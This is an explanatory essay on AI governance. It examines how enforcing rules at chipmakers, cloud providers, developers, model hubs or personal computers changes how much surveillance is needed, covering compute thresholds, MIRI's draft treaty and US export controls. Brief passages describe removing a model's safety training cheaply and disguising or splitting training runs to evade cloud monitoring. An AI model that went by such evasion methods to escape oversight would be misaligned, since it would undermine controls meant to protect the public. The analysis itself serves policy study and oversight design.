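# How the place where AI rules are enforced decides how much surveillance they need

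## What is the claim, and at which points can AI rules be enforced?

Governments have started to write rules for artificial intelligence, and each rule needs a place where officials can check that people follow it. They can check at the factories that make the chips, in the large data centres where developers train AI models, at the websites and companies that distribute finished models to the public, or on people's own computers. The number of parties to watch varies enormously between these places. One company, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, while hundreds of millions of people own a computer that can run some kind of AI model.

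Some researchers conclude from this difference that the amount of surveillance an AI rule needs depends on where it is enforced. In the strongest form of this claim, the strictness of the rule hardly matters. A government could ban the training of very large models and enforce the ban by dealing with a few dozen companies, learning almost nothing about private citizens. Enforcing a much milder rule about which models people may run at home would require it to look inside private computers. If that is right, a person who fears surveillance can accept the ban and still oppose the milder rule.

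In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) applied this argument to compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Cloud companies rent out compute, and a government could require them to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. If the requirement covered only direct buyers of very large amounts, they wrote, it "would impose almost no privacy burdens on consumers". They also warned that intrusive compute rules could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and they asked governments to exclude small-scale computing. Their claim about privacy applies only to rules that contain this exclusion.

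### Training, weights and inference

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. During training, developers run huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and software adjusts the weights step by step to improve its outputs. The final weights determine how the model behaves. Training takes more computation than any other single step in a model's life. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and the total depends mainly on the number of weights and the amount of training data.

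*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out at length the case for governing AI through compute. It reports that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise over thirteen years. Chips improved over that time, but the rise came mostly from developers buying more of them. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield are among the paper's authors, so it and their shorter article are not independent sources.

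Inference is the use of a finished model, in which a computer runs an input through the weights and produces an answer. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model of early 2024 took perhaps a few dozen chips, while training one took tens of thousands. But inference for all users combined consumes most of the world's AI compute. Amazon's cloud division once estimated that inference made up 90% of the workload. A hall full of AI chips is therefore more likely to be used for inference than for training.

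A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell the model's answers, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Publication is hard to undo because copies cost almost nothing and work as well as the original. Customers who buy answers have to accept the developer's safeguards, while people who hold the weights can cheaply train the model further. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who spent $200 and used one graphics processor to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same freedom to modify it.

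### The chain from chip-making machines to personal computers

The chain begins with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and according to ASML's *2025 Annual Report*, the Dutch company is the only manufacturer of EUV systems in the world. Chipmakers can also print advanced chips with older deep-ultraviolet machines by exposing a layer several times, but this adds steps and cost.

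The next point where rules can be enforced is fabrication. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) cites the same research, which puts Samsung of South Korea second at 5.9% and SMIC of China third at 5.4%. These shares cover all kinds of chips, not just advanced ones. TSMC's lead in advanced chips has been larger still, with about 90% of production in 2020 according to Sastry and colleagues, and Samsung making the rest. SMIC is especially important to watch because a rule that Washington and its allies impose through TSMC does not bind a Chinese factory, and SMIC's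 revenue grew by 20% in the second quarter alone.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips in quantity. Nvidia is usually said to have more than 90% of the market, but that figure covers only data-centre GPUs, the graphics-derived processors on which most AI runs. It somewhat overstates Nvidia's position because it leaves out other chips, such as Google's TPUs. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Google's whole holding of about 5 million H100-equivalents is roughly a quarter of the world's total, so TPUs alone make up about a fifth.

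Ownership of the finished chips, which go to data centres, has become more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller clouds, developers that own their hardware, and others owned roughly a quarter, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes compute rented abroad and smuggled chips, which one estimate put at more than 100,000 in 2024. Large data centres are also few in number, with about 140 in the largest size class in 2023, according to an estimate cited by Sastry and colleagues.

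Developers are the next point at which rules can be enforced, and most of them rent their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the five with the most compute in 2025 and 2026. Its detailed estimates so far cover only American developers, and some Chinese developers compete with far less hardware, so more than five organisations are worth watching. Sastry and colleagues put the number in the tens. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so an official with access to a handful of cloud companies can find them there too. Those cloud companies also have many other customers. Most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and some of it is used to choose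 advertisements.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, many more parties can distribute or run it. People download the weights from model hubs, of which Hugging Face is the largest and Alibaba's ModelScope the best-known Chinese counterpart. They can also pay a host to run the model for them. Epoch AI notes that the big American clouds all host open-weight models alongside closed ones, and that dozens of smaller companies do the same. Both kinds of service are cheap to set up, since offering a download takes only a server and selling a model's answers takes only a few good chips.

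The last point where rules can be enforced is the machines people own. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, so hundreds of millions are in use, and many laptops and phones can run small models without a graphics card.

### What makes enforcement invasive

Counting the companies an official deals with is only a first step in measuring invasiveness, because the number of people observed can be very different. Invasiveness has three parts: how many people are observed, how much is learned about each of them, and what search powers enforcement requires.

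A rule requiring TSMC to report how many AI chips it ships and to whom would cover a few corporate buyers, reveal the size of their orders, and need nothing stronger than a right to inspect business records. Identity checks on large cloud customers would cover perhaps hundreds or thousands of firms and reveal who they are and how much they rent. Both rules score low on every part.

Suppose a government orders one large hosting company to read its customers' questions and report the suspicious ones. The government needs no power to enter anyone's home, yet it observes millions of people and learns what they asked about their health, marriages and work. This rule looks as modest as the one for TSMC if we count only enforcement points, but under the second part of the definition it may be worse than an inspection of the hardware in someone's study. The strong claim therefore needs a qualification,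 because a concentrated enforcement point keeps surveillance low only if the company that controls it can enforce the rule without observing the people who use its products or services.

### When a concentrated point is a useful one

A chokepoint is an enforcement point that few actors control and that the regulated activity cannot easily avoid. It is useful only if the activity actually passes through it, people who are turned away have few substitutes, the activity is visible there, and whoever controls it can tell forbidden use from permitted use.

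The American gasoline tax shows these conditions at work. The federal tax generally falls due when gasoline leaves a terminal, the depot where tanker trucks load, rather than when a driver fills up. The country has somewhat more than a thousand terminals and well over a hundred thousand filling stations. Practically all gasoline passes through a terminal, where meters record every gallon leaving, and drivers cannot refine their own. Nearly all of it is burned in vehicles whose fuel is taxable, so nobody has to check how each gallon is used. Drivers pay the tax through the pump price, without the tax office learning who they are.

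Diesel meets the first three conditions but fails the last. It is subject to road tax when it fuels trucks but not when it fuels tractors or furnaces, and a terminal operator cannot know how each gallon will be used. Since the 1990s, federal law has required suppliers to dye untaxed diesel red, and inspectors may stop a truck and take a sample from its tank. Most of the tax is still collected at the terminal, but enforcing the distinction between taxed and untaxed uses has moved to the roadside, where inspectors search individual vehicles.

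In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should impose liability on parties who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly profit from it but might be able to prevent it. Examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without a right to work. Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers, who can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate, from whistleblowers, who report it. This distinction also applies to AI, where it affects privacy. A cloud company that turns away an unlicensed customer acts as a gatekeeper, and the state need not learn of it. If the law requires the company to report on its customers, the state acquires a record of them.

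The four conditions conflict along the AI supply chain. ASML is the narrowest point, but it knows the least about how the chips will be used. Its machines print processors for phones as well as data centres, and Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022. Cutting off a factory's access to EUV machines therefore blocks everything it would have made with them, not just AI chips.

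Cloud companies are better placed because they can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type, for how long and with how much internet traffic. Heim and colleagues note that training and inference tend to leave different traces, since a cluster serving customers exchanges data with the internet constantly, while a training cluster mostly reads from local storage. These traces may be enough to spot a very large training run, but they reveal little about what the model is for. A company that hosts the model can find that out by reading what its users type. Enforcers closer to the consumer can therefore better distinguish forbidden from permitted use, but they also observe more people. Upstream enforcement suits rules whose violations show up in the amount of compute used, but not rules about its purpose.

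### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Developers need three technical inputs to make a model (data, algorithms and compute), as well as skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the most governable of these because it combines four properties: large amounts of it are detectable, its owner can exclude others from using it, it is quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They rated each input and the resulting trained model as follows.

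| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, but they rest mostly on physical facts. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its owner needs a large building, a power connection and permits. Chips are also rivalrous, meaning that two customers cannot use the same chip at once, and whoever possesses a chip can switch it off. Once someone has published an algorithm, by contrast, readers can copy it for free, and withdrawing the original changes little. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption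 algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are also easier to quantify, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team.

Detectability is the weakest of the four as an argument for light surveillance. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what runs inside it. Most large data centres house general-purpose hardware, so the building alone proves little. To learn more, officials need the operator to monitor its customers and report on them, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this raises privacy concerns. How much the operator must disclose depends on the rule. A compute threshold, which applies only above a set amount of training compute or cluster size, requires far less disclosure than a rule about content would.

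Control over chips gives a government a good deal of influence over who makes frontier models and much less over who ends up with a copy. In the column for trained models, the mark for concentration is high because few organisations can make a frontier model. The medium mark for excludability fits a model whose developer guards the weights on its own servers, but not an open-weight model, from which nobody can be excluded. Sastry and colleagues compare training AI models to enriching uranium, another slow, expensive process that depends on a scarce physical input. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable model. Another difference is that model weights, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied a million times at almost no cost.

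### How many violations a rule can tolerate

The place where a rule is enforced may not alone decide how much surveillance it needs. Rules also differ in the share of violations that enforcers must prevent for the rule to serve its purpose. A fuel tax that misses 3% of the gallons still brings in about 97% of the money, so the tax office can accept the loss. A rule to keep the public from obtaining a model that can design new pathogens might fail after a single leak, because whoever runs the leaked copy can spread the designs, a danger that Sastry and colleagues raise themselves. Officials who need to stop most violations can work at the model hubs and cloud providers. If they need to stop all of them, they have to follow the last copies onto people's own machines, and whether limits on finished weights require that is disputed. Stopping every violation is easier for frontier training, as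 long as it takes many thousands of chips in a few large buildings, because all violators are then nearly equally easy to find.

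## What has to be watched to limit frontier training?

Governments that limit frontier training, or want to, usually write the limit as a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses the same number, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would ban large runs altogether. They write that they would rather limit what a model can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities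 before training.

Existing laws require developers above the threshold to file reports and take precautions. Enforcing a ban would require much the same information about who has enough chips and what those chips are being used for. A ban would also give developers a stronger reason to hide a training run, so officials would have to verify the information more carefully.

### The size of a 10^26 FLOP run

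Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers have commonly used for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak, is a realistic average. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a developer who wants to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time needs

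10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 7.8×10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

The chips alone cost a billion dollars at the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025, about $500,000 for sixteen H100s. This cluster would draw about 40 megawatts before cooling, based on the power figure Sastry and colleagues give for 20,000 chips. With cooling it would draw around 50 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 40,000 American homes.

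Such a site is hard to hide because building it involves many outsiders, from the power company to the contractors who install transformers and cooling plant. Nearly all the electricity leaves the building as heat, which thermal cameras on satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

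A developer could use fewer chips by training for longer. Training for a full year would take about 8,000 chips, which is close to the smallest number that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find. Lowering the threshold has a much larger effect, because the number of chips needed falls in proportion.

| Training compute | Where the line appears | H100s for a 90-day run | Power before cooling |
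|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | US order of 2023, California | 32,000 | 40 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft, ban on new models | 320 | 400 kW |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft, ban on further training of existing models | 32 | 40 kW |
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft, start of monitoring | 3 | 4 kW |

A 400-kilowatt load is about what a large supermarket uses, and 4 kilowatts is about what an electric oven uses. The claim that a training rule's strictness hardly affects the surveillance it needs is therefore true only if strictness means what the rule requires above its compute threshold, and not how low that threshold is. Replacing a reporting duty at 10^26 operations with a ban leaves officials watching the same few sites, but lowering the threshold to 10^22 means they have to look for machines that fit in a cupboard.

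### From sales records to inspection

Enforcing a training threshold of 10^26 operations would start with the sellers. Chip designers and the companies that assemble servers would report who bought data-centre chips, how many they bought, and where the chips were delivered. Officials could ignore every buyer with fewer than a few thousand chips, and would learn only the size of some companies' orders. The records would go out of date as soon as a buyer resold its chips.

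Registration of large clusters corrects for that, because the duty falls on whoever owns the chips now. The owner tells an agency where the cluster is, what chips it contains and how they are connected. Executive Order 14110 required this for clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, or between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format. That threshold was too high for the order's own purposes, because the 32,000-chip site in the example would have stayed off the register and could still have finished a 10^26-operation run in three months. A register would have to start at about 8,000 chips to catch every site that could finish such a run within a year.

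The owner of a cluster is often a cloud company, and the developer is its customer, so the next step is to check the identity of large customers. The example run uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $140 million at $2 each, a typical price in 2025. For a rental that large, the cloud company has negotiated a contract, knows who signed it and has probably looked at the customer's finances. A legal duty would mainly require it to find out which parent company or government is really paying.

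Developers would then report the runs themselves. A minimal report gives the developer's name, the location, the start date and the expected FLOP. Even this is commercially sensitive, because competitors would like to know when a company's next model is due. Fuller reports could include the training code, the data and the results of safety tests. The more data a government asks for, the more it learns about people outside the company whose words or records are in it.

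Finally, inspectors check whether the declarations are true. They can count chips, compare the electricity bill with the declared computation, and repeat a sample of the work to see whether the results match. To do this, they need a right to enter business premises, which many governments already use in other industries. Scher and colleagues point to American nuclear plants, where the regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each site, and to slaughterhouses, which may not operate without an inspector present.

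At a threshold of 10^26, these steps together mean watching a few dozen companies and their staff. They reveal a good deal about the companies' plans and, if the reports stay short, almost nothing about anyone else. No step involves entering a home or reading what members of the public type into a chatbot.

### What cloud companies can see without reading customers' data

Most of this work would fall to cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the best account of what they could do. Lennart Heim also led the shorter article on compute and privacy, so it is unsurprising that the two agree. The paper gives cloud companies four roles. As securers, they protect models and training data against theft. As record keepers, they store high-level information about who used how much compute, which helps officials trace a model after an incident. As verifiers,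 they check who their customers are and whether a reported training run matches what the hardware did. As enforcers, they refuse or withdraw service, for example from a developer that lacks a required licence.

Securing a model against thieves involves no state surveillance and is in the customer's interest. Refusing service makes the company a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense. Record keeping is riskier for privacy, because records made for one purpose can be used for others, and a government can later order the company to hand them over.

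The records are limited to what the company can see from outside the customer's programs. Heim and colleagues argue that billing details and basic data on hardware use would probably let the company develop methods to recognise a large training run and measure its compute. To learn what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, the company would at present need access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues say this needs further research.

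These records suit a compute threshold as long as customers are honest. Someone training a model could add internet traffic to make the work look like inference, or split the job among several accounts. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. They also note that some developers are their own cloud provider. Google, for example, cannot independently check itself, so officials would have to supervise such firms directly.

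The precedents Heim and colleagues offer are mixed evidence that cloud checks would need little surveillance. Airlines verify passengers' identities, banks watch for money laundering, and in some countries telecommunications companies must store data on their customers' activities. In each case a few companies enforce a rule for the state, but the rule covers practically the whole adult population. Cloud checks would be narrower because of their size limit. Heim and colleagues have in mind customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Executive Order 14110 directed the checks only at foreign customers. The paper proposes including domestic customers too, but only those using compute at frontier scale.

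### The agreement drafted at MIRI

MIRI's draft would use these tools to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI is a nonprofit whose leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Its Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses for negotiators to revise.

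The draft bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers had already passed that limit by 2025: DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3×10^24. The limit is low partly to leave a buffer, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute each year. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need permission. The developer must submit all the training code and give officials supervised access to all the data, and an American and a Chinese inspector must both be physically present and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods from an approved list, and the Technical Body can demand copies of the model and order a pause. Runs below 10^22 need no permission.

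Hardware monitoring would cover any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, whether its chips are in one place or linked by fast connections. Three standard eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed this limit. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would also have to update a register of the clusters every 90 days, with serial numbers where available, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chip. Large data centres could stay where they are under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely.

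Verification would be continuous inside declared facilities. The draft's list of methods includes resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and functions built into the chips. If the Technical Body cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must turn them off. The draft provides for challenge inspections at undeclared sites. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and meanwhile officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The United States and China must both agree to each challenge inspection, and no country has to accept more than 20 a year.

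Scher and colleagues set the line at 16 chips partly to leave hobbyists alone. Few individuals own that much AI hardware, which costs about half a million dollars, and nobody would reach the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. The draft therefore needs no access to ordinary people's computers. But a university department, a hospital or a medium-sized company can afford 16 chips, so the number of organisations being monitored would rise from a few dozen to many thousands. Reviewing their training data is also more intrusive than counting their chips. A hospital that trains a model on patient records could pass 10^22 FLOP with three H100s in about three months. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to encounter health records and banking data, so they require access logs and protections against copying. They also let the Technical Body exempt medical technology and other safe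 uses. These safeguards are sensible, but a 10^26 FLOP threshold would not need them, because the hospital's training would fall well below it.

The draft lets people go on using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Scher and colleagues say that preventing their use is not feasible because developers have published the weights of many of these models. The draft instead bans further training of any existing model above 10^23 FLOP, on the theory that large modifications can still be stopped.

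That theory does not fit well with the 16-chip threshold. By the paper's figures, which assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, sixteen H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They would therefore reach 10^23 in about ten weeks. Someone with a published model and a legal, undeclared cluster could break the ban on further training in less than three months, and an inspector would find nothing unusual. The ban on new models is much less vulnerable, since few violators would wait two years. To prevent this, the coalition would have to watch smaller clusters, and the paper already describes finding clusters of 16 as a challenge.

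Existing models are also treated leniently because Scher and colleagues, writing in August 2025, did not think that running them would substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Inspectors therefore only had to establish that chips were doing inference, which can be done by connecting the chips with cables too slow for training. Checking what a model is being used for is much harder. If a model could cause a catastrophe in use, Scher and colleagues write, governments would have to control inference as well, and this "would require more invasive measures". Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, and by that reasoning each improvement weakens the case for monitoring only training.

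### Limits on research

The most intrusive part of the draft restricts what people may research. It covers research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training outside monitored facilities, and work on better AI chips. A division of the Technical Body would sort this research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a banned category. The ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing the research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

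Scher and colleagues dislike the research limits but include them to keep ordinary computers from becoming dangerous. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, the size of the clusters that need watching under the chip limits would fall just as fast, until ordinary computers needed watching too. They doubt anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they add that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

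To verify that researchers are not doing forbidden work, governments would interview them, track where former AI researchers work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. The paper estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work.

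Oversight of those people is much more intrusive than a chip register, which records what a company owns for the government. Researchers could be interviewed about their current ideas and penalized for pursuing the wrong ones. A ban on publishing affects readers as well as authors, and in the United States it would also raise First Amendment problems. Scher and colleagues cite the law that makes some nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even in private hands, and they acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved. A court might have settled the question in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

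The draft's central trade-off is to place a particular profession under surveillance so that the public can be exempt. The number of people affected is still small compared with the hundreds of millions who own computers. It is doubtful that this arrangement would hold, because a new training method is as easy to copy as published weights. The draft concedes that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. It also cites the old American export controls on cryptography as a precedent, although the attempt to restrict RSA failed.

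A government could adopt chip limits without research limits. The rule would intrude little on privacy, but it would gradually stop working unless the government kept lowering the threshold. How quickly that happens depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. Someone who wants a two- or three-year pause at 10^26 could reasonably do without the research ban. MIRI proposes a halt that may last decades, and it is hard to see how chip limits alone could sustain one that long.

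### Enforcing the limit without every country

Any limit on training has to deal with countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

They think a coalition led by both could still control training without every country joining, because everyone else would depend on its members for chips and the means to make them. Besides ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, they point to the two or three companies that dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips require. They also estimate that only two or three plants can run the production lines TSMC uses to make most AI chips. The coalition would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, while members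 could keep buying chips and using them under supervision. Outsiders could still rent compute in members' data centres, under the same monitoring. Taiwan, whose status makes treaty membership awkward, could accept the rules through a side agreement, as it does with nuclear inspections.

This argument is good for new chips, because a country outside the coalition would need many years to copy the supply chain, and its existing chips would age in the meantime. It is less convincing for the chips such a country already has, which is why the draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, unspecified means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. The nuclear precedent also has limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has so far survived these four additional nuclear powers,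 but the authors believe that a single superintelligence anywhere would be a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, so their coalition would have to prevent every attempt to build one.

Limiting frontier training also depends on whether China joins the coalition. If it did, the coalition would have nearly all the chips, factories and expertise. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would be trying to restrain the country with the second most advanced AI industry, which makes some of its own chips. That is the situation today, and the export controls that Washington has built since October 2022 are the closest thing to a real test of it.

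### Chip controls in practice

So far, chips have leaked past export controls, and governments have then widened the rules. Smugglers typically buy through front companies in a third country, give a false destination and send the servers on. The estimate of more than 100,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 is three times the number in the 10^26 example. These chips would not make a frontier cluster while scattered among many buyers, but a government could gather them behind its own borders. Even Taiwan, where TSMC is based, had gaps in its law. *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* (James, 2026) reported in June that the government was considering new rules that would let it prosecute the diversion of AI servers as a crime.

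Chips can also reach Chinese companies without being smuggled. Since November 2023, American rules have required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a broader Biden-era rule on AI chips, which left some doubt about what still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have taken advantage of this doubt to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without licences. The government confirmed that the 2023 requirement was still in force only on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

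The agency in charge, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, had only 500 to 600 employees in 2024 to cover every kind of controlled export, and only about a dozen officers abroad to visit buyers. It therefore relies on sellers to investigate their customers, even though sellers earn money from each sale. Kraakman's accountants and lawyers make good gatekeepers because they gain comparatively little from the misconduct they could stop, whereas a chip company with a large order has more to gain. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule that followed within days as the first policy response to the scandal.

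That rule closes a gap in export controls on cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese developer that could not legally buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country. Since 19 November 2026, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and those that already serve them have 90 days to get one.

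The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 15,840, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. In 90 days they could perform about 2.4×10^24 FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the 10^26 run. Data centres that pool their work count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a job across linked sites. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely diversion points. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if someone files reports on the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips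 in overseas data centres* (2026).

The rule is an imperfect model for a training limit because it restricts customers by nationality and covers inference as well as training, but it shows what officials ask for when buyers get around a chokepoint. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. They need to know how much each covered customer uses, but usually nothing about the content of that use. The bureau had tried a similar approach in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for some chips sold to China itself. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists identity checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions. Over four years the controls have spread from chip shipments to foreign subsidiaries and then to cloud customers, reaching more companies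 in more countries at each stage without requiring searches of home computers.

One exemption in the November rule may require more intrusive monitoring than the rest of the rule. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it sees no comparable security threat in them. A data centre that rents chips to a large Chinese retailer now has to know whether the retailer is using them to recommend products or to train a language model. Billing records don't show this, so the operator can either trust the customer's word or inspect its code, which is more intrusive than checking bills.

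It is too early to tell whether the rule works, since the deadline for existing customers falls in February 2027. It is also unclear how well a modestly sized licensing office can check ownership chains across the world, and more staff would probably help it more than more powers. The failure in the spring of 2026 came from a rule that companies could read in two ways, and in the Megaspeed case officials suspect a buyer that any thorough check should have examined closely. Neither problem required surveillance of the public. The November rule also formally removed an export classification for AI model weights, part of the Biden-era rule that the government had never enforced.

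## How far can model hubs and hosting companies stop the spread of finished weights?

The US government's first attempt to control model weights themselves was an export classification introduced in January 2025 and removed in November 2026. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It exempted any model whose developer had published its weights, because the Biden administration judged that the benefits of open weights still outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, on the theory that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free. As open models improved, more closed models would therefore have become exempt.

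No general rule on published weights has replaced it. A government that wants to limit the spread of a finished model can act on the developer before publication, or on the hubs, hosts and businesses that use the model afterwards. None of these measures stops a person who already has a copy, and a computer big enough to run it, from using it. The number of such people depends mostly on the size of the model.

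### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at full speed, a computer has to keep all the weights in fast memory. Developers commonly store each weight, or parameter, as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. Users can round the weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, and usually lose only a little accuracy. The weights then need

memory in gigabytes ≈ 0.5 × parameters in billions.

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes 15 gigabytes of memory, plus a few more for the text it is processing. The better gaming cards have 24 or 32 gigabytes, so the model fits on one. Models of this size can do serious work. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model with 36 billion parameters, or 18 gigabytes at 4 bits, that beat Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra on a test of command-line programming and on one of tool use in banking. The closed model GPT-5.6 Luna was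 ahead of it on factual accuracy and on reasoning over long documents.

Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the announcement on Kimi, Moonshot's product site. That is almost a hundred times as many as a 30-billion-parameter model has, and the weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Eighteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each could just hold them, but in practice a buyer would need three eight-chip servers. Newer chips have more memory, which lowers the price, but a buyer still has to spend at least 2 million yuan, a little under $300,000, according to 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*.

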